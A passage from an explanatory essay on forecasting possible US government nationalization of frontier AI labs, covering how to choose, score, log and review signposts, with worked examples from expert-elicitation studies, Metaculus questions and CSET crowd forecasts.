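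|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The House or Senate passes a bill authorizing control of labs | 5% | 30% | 3.2% | 2.6 points | 11% |
| The government buys a stake in a lab | 40% | 6% | 3.5% | 1.2 points | 0.9% |
| A lab's researchers move to a military base | 0.1% | 90% | 4.4% | 0.2 points | 1.4% |

The average change is the sum of each possible move's size multiplied by its probability. For the bill, a 5% chance that the forecast rises 25.5 points and a 95% chance that it falls 1.3 points give an average change of about 2.6 points.

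The forecasts with and without the stake, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 4.5%. If someone gives the stake a 40% chance and would then raise the forecast to 15%, that case alone contributes 6% (40% × 15%) to the average. This is more than the 4.5% they started with, so one of their numbers has to change.

The last column follows McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, who measure the distance between a new forecast p and an old forecast q as:

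D = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

For the bill, D is 0.352 if it passes and 0.0023 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by 5% and 95%, is 0.0198. Learning the answer to the main question would be worth −q × ln(q) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q), which is 0.184 when q is 4.5%. The bill is therefore worth about 11% of the maximum.

The move to a military base has a likelihood ratio of about 190, compared with 9 for the bill, but it is so improbable that the bill is about eight times as informative. The stake could easily happen but would barely change the forecast.

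### Whether experts can write better questions

The *Conditional Trees* study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 2022 to October 2023, tested a way of finding informative questions. Its main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records). Each interviewee named an event, often for 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. They then assumed it had happened and named another for a later date. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is a conditional tree.

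The team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters made a snap judgment on each question in about a minute, then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the thirteen tree questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were nine times as informative on average. Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that result. The best tree question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them, scored 6.3% of the maximum, so even it left the raters with nearly all of their uncertainty. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

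The comparison was somewhat unfair to the forecasting sites, which don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. With only eight raters, one strong opinion could also raise a question's average. The first round of filtering worked poorly. As a check, the team kept one low-ranked question picked at random, and a separate group of eleven experts later rated it the second most informative of the questions resolving by 2030.

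The two groups sometimes disagreed about what an event would mean. If pathogens capable of causing extinction became feasible, the superforecasters would on average nearly double their estimate of extinction from AI, while the experts would lower theirs. This is another reason for people who share a list of signposts to judge each one separately first.

Interviewees also tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the question writers sometimes loosened the conditions to make a Yes more likely. The same habit would fill a list of nationalization signposts with events like sudden government seizures of labs. A simple correction is to ask for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, although a few less likely ones, such as the bill above, may still be worth including.

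All these scores measure how far people expected to change their minds. The researchers plan to check whether people do so when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. In August 2024 the institute posted the main question and four of the most informative indicators on the public site Metaculus, where *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites forecasts on each indicator and on extinction given each answer.

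### From scenarios to questions that have resolved

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in frontier development, tried a similar approach over two days. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause to human extinction. Experts listed and ranked the developments that would push the world toward each, and the organizers turned roughly the top twenty into forecast questions. About twenty people took part, and an average of five or six answered each question.

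Many of the questions were conditional. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power for training by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. That gap seems informative, but weighting it requires the chance of a catastrophe by 2025, and the published results give only a 2030 figure of 80%. The threshold for a "moderate catastrophe" was also low, since a disaster counted if it led a senior official from one of five major powers to express concern publicly.

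On a question that is still open, participants gave a 70% chance that a for-profit company would develop the first transformative AI. They gave a nonprofit, a government project and a nationalized company roughly 10% each.

At least one of the forecasts seems to have been far off. Participants gave mandatory reporting of large training runs a 15% chance by 2026, but Biden's executive order, since revoked, required it in October 2023.

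The workshop also gave a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit to constrain the development or deployment of AI capabilities before 2027. That deadline is weeks away. A similar Metaculus question with a deadline one year earlier resolved No.

### Combining questions into an index

Some signposts, such as military dependence on AI, are too broad to capture with one forecasting question. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried combining several questions. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) broke three scenarios for 2025 into predictors, such as rising tension between the US and China, and chose measurable quantities for each. They asked a crowd to forecast these quantities on CSET's platform, Foretell.

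The method compares each crowd forecast with a projection of the past trend:

trend departure = (forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% interval

For example, the trend projected $635 billion of trade between the US and China in 2020, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, a departure of −0.8 interval widths from the trend. The actual figure was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5, so the crowd's error was 0.3. Dividing by the interval width puts trade, visas and opinion polls on a common scale, and it gives more weight to a given change when the quantity is usually stable.

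The four measures of tension departed by 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0 toward more tension, averaging about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace only a tenth raised the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues didn't combine the predictors into a score for each scenario because they had too few measures, and another layer of weights would have magnified the errors.

Sixteen of these questions had resolved when CSET checked the results. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports an average error of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projections. The crowd did better on eight questions, worse on three and about the same on five. The sample is small, and some forecasters may have seen partial data for the period they were predicting.

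The crowd's mistakes are especially relevant to nationalization. It expected Pentagon contracts and grants for AI to rise well above the trend, but they fell below it. An index of military dependence based on those forecasts would have pointed in the wrong direction. Rising Pentagon spending also predicted two of the three scenarios, so it couldn't have distinguished between those two even if the crowd had been right.

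For a later CSET project, Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, surveyed 17 people with a professional interest in the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley and divided them into those who expected it to improve and those who didn't. The optimists expected large technology companies to win more defense contracts, but the crowd agreed with the others. Nearly half the optimists also thought a stronger technology industry would improve the relationship, while none of the others did. A crowd can help settle whether companies will win more contracts, but not what a stronger industry would mean for the relationship. Two nationalization forecasters might likewise agree on the chance of a federal stake but disagree about how much it matters.

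### The Brier score

The usual score for a forecast of a Yes-or-No question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and lower scores are better. At one point the crowd on Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) gave a 10% chance of a commitment before 2026. The answer was No, so that forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If the answer had been Yes, it would have scored (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

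Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score, where lower is better. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 0% and 0.13 for a forecast of 30%.

The forecaster has to fix the scoring date in advance, because anyone can score well on the last forecast before a deadline, when the answer is nearly obvious. Near its deadline, the same Metaculus question stood at 0.5%, which scores 0.000025. For a signpost meant to give early warning, the forecaster might score the estimates made on the day the question opened and six months before it closed.

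Forecasters can have a good average score on short-term questions about signposts even if the signposts don't predict nationalization. Suppose two people both give a 40% chance that the government will take a stake in a lab. If it does, one would raise their nationalization forecast to 6% and the other to 40%. Their Brier scores on the stake question will be identical whether or not the government takes one.

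Forecasters can't score both halves of a conditional forecast. Metaculus also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive if the labs made their joint commitment, and when it would arrive if they didn't. Metaculus annulled the first half after the labs missed the deadline, so nobody can learn how accurate that half was.

The link to the end state needs other evidence. Forecasters can test it on past cases in other industries, if those cases weren't used to choose the signpost. They can also test shorter links in the chain, such as whether a lab that sells shares to the government in 2027 will give the government a board seat by the end of 2028. Tracking several labs over several years would provide at least a few results. Even if forecasts of the early links prove accurate, the last link, from partial control to control of training and release, would remain largely a matter of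 judgment.

### Writing down what would change your mind

In the IAPS workshop, the participants' first forecasts explained 90% of the variation in their last ones (an R² of 0.9). R² can be high even when forecasts move, and it would have been exactly 1 if all eleven participants had added ten points. Most did raise their forecasts, but *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that the changes were fairly small on average. Participants ended about as uncertain as they began, with 90% intervals that averaged 48.9 points wide at first and 50.1 at the end.

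Nobody can check afterward whether participants were right to change their forecasts so little. Before seeing the data, each participant could have written down how many of the 35 innovations would have to be government-led to raise their forecast by ten points. A small change would then have meant either that the count fell short of that number or that the participant ignored it.

Each entry in a signpost list should likewise commit the forecaster to a probability for either answer. For the bill in the first table, the entry would read: "If either chamber passes it by June 30, 2028, I go to 30%. If neither does, I go to 3.2%." People easily forget the second half because nothing happens on July 1, 2028 to remind them. Most of the drop to 3.2% should come gradually as the deadline approaches.

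The entry should also record the date, the reason and, eventually, the outcome. MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023) found that even US intelligence agencies had no established practice of storing past forecasts centrally with their outcomes, and usually expressed forecasts in words such as "likely".

### How a list goes wrong

**Signposts expire too early.** Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked about a pause in all training runs above a certain size. At one point forecasters gave it a 2.5% chance. The question closed on January 1, 2026, about ten months before Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model. That delay might not have met the criteria, but a forecaster with only this question on their list would have had no open signpost to compare it with. A forecaster can avoid this by reviewing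 each signpost before it expires and, if it is still useful, writing a new one with a later date. They shouldn't extend the old one, because then a missed deadline would never count against anybody.

**Forecasters may be tempted to loosen their criteria after the fact.** The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that in 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on controlling the pace of AI. This wouldn't fulfill a forecast of a joint commitment by the labs, because the signatories were employees asking the government to act. The September accord is harder to score. The companies themselves signed it, but controls and audits aren't clearly a commitment to limit capabilities.

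The forecaster should resolve the question as written and add a better one if the criteria missed something important. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) uses the term "resolution council" for the people named in advance to settle disputes. It helps if the council's members don't know who forecast what.

**Officials or labs react to a published list.** Forecasts reach people in power. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If officials know forecasters are watching for a certain kind of order, they can use a contract instead. A lab that delays a launch at the government's request can blame a technical problem.

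Suppose a sign appears in 60% of futures with nationalization and 20% of those without it, a ratio of three. If officials planning a takeover learn to hide the sign half the time, the first figure falls to 30% and the ratio to 1.5. The sign is then much less useful, though its definition hasn't changed. Signs that are hard to avoid, such as a new statute or a large budget, keep more of their value. A forecaster can also keep part of the list private and leave a dated copy with someone trustworthy, so that others can check it later.

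Forecasters could manipulate a public crowd forecast to promote the policies they want. Page and colleagues warn of this risk but thought it was worth taking.

Publishing a forecast of nationalization can change how likely it is. The IAPS researchers worry that overconfident claims about a US project could lead other countries to start their own and set off an arms race. Those rival projects would then give the US a reason to start one. A forecast can also make a takeover less likely, if a lab reads it and offers officials enough access to make a takeover unnecessary.

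The published probability should include these reactions, because it is supposed to describe what will happen. Adding a second probability that assumes a particular reaction doesn't occur also helps. Publishing the full range matters because "6%, and plausibly 2% to 11%" gives a foreign government much less reason to panic than "nationalization is coming". A forecaster who also campaigns for a policy should disclose that. The group behind *AI 2027*, for example, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

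**Updating on both news and market prices can count the same evidence twice.** Suppose the government buys a stake in a lab, and the forecaster assigns the purchase a likelihood ratio of 2, raising the forecast from 6% to 11%. The same news moves a prediction market from 30% to 40%, multiplying its odds by about 1.6. Treating the market's move as another signpost would raise the forecast to 17%. But traders were reacting to the same purchase, so the forecaster should use either the news or the price.

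A price that moves before any news is more interesting, since somebody may know something, unless hardly anyone is trading.

### A review schedule

For a list of about ten signposts, this schedule is a reasonable compromise between reviewing so often that people are tempted to react to noise and so rarely that expired entries pile up.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Once a month | Check the named sources, mark each signpost Yes, No or unclear, and make the changes written down in advance |
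| Within a week of a sign worth 10 decibans or more | Recalculate all three end states and check whether the sign repeats earlier evidence |
| Every three months | Score the questions that have closed, update the chances for the rest and recalculate how informative each one is |
| Every January | Ask someone who didn't write the list to look for loopholes and missing end states |
| After the presidential election in November 2028 and the inauguration in January 2029 | Revise the chances that existing controls will survive |

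At the monthly review, the forecaster should apply the planned changes rather than reconsider them. If a planned change now looks wrong, the forecaster can record a different one and the reason for it, but should keep the original in the log. Comparing the two after a year shows whether departing from the plan has helped.

A signpost should leave the active list in any of these cases:

- It has happened or expired, and the forecaster has recorded the result.
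- Its share of the maximum has stayed below 0.5% for two quarterly reviews in a row.
- The event has become routine under every end state.
- Its source has stopped publishing, and no other source can settle it.
- Officials or labs have found a cheap way to avoid or imitate it.

The 0.5% threshold is arbitrary, but choosing one in advance prevents arguments over keeping a favorite signpost. The federal stake signpost in the first table would stay on the list at 0.9%, though a few more routine purchases could bring it below the threshold.

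Forecasters should never retire a signpost because its result was unwelcome. They should decide which signposts to retire at the start of a review, before anyone checks the latest news, and keep retired entries in the record with their scores. A replacement is dated from when it joins the list and gets no credit for earlier events.
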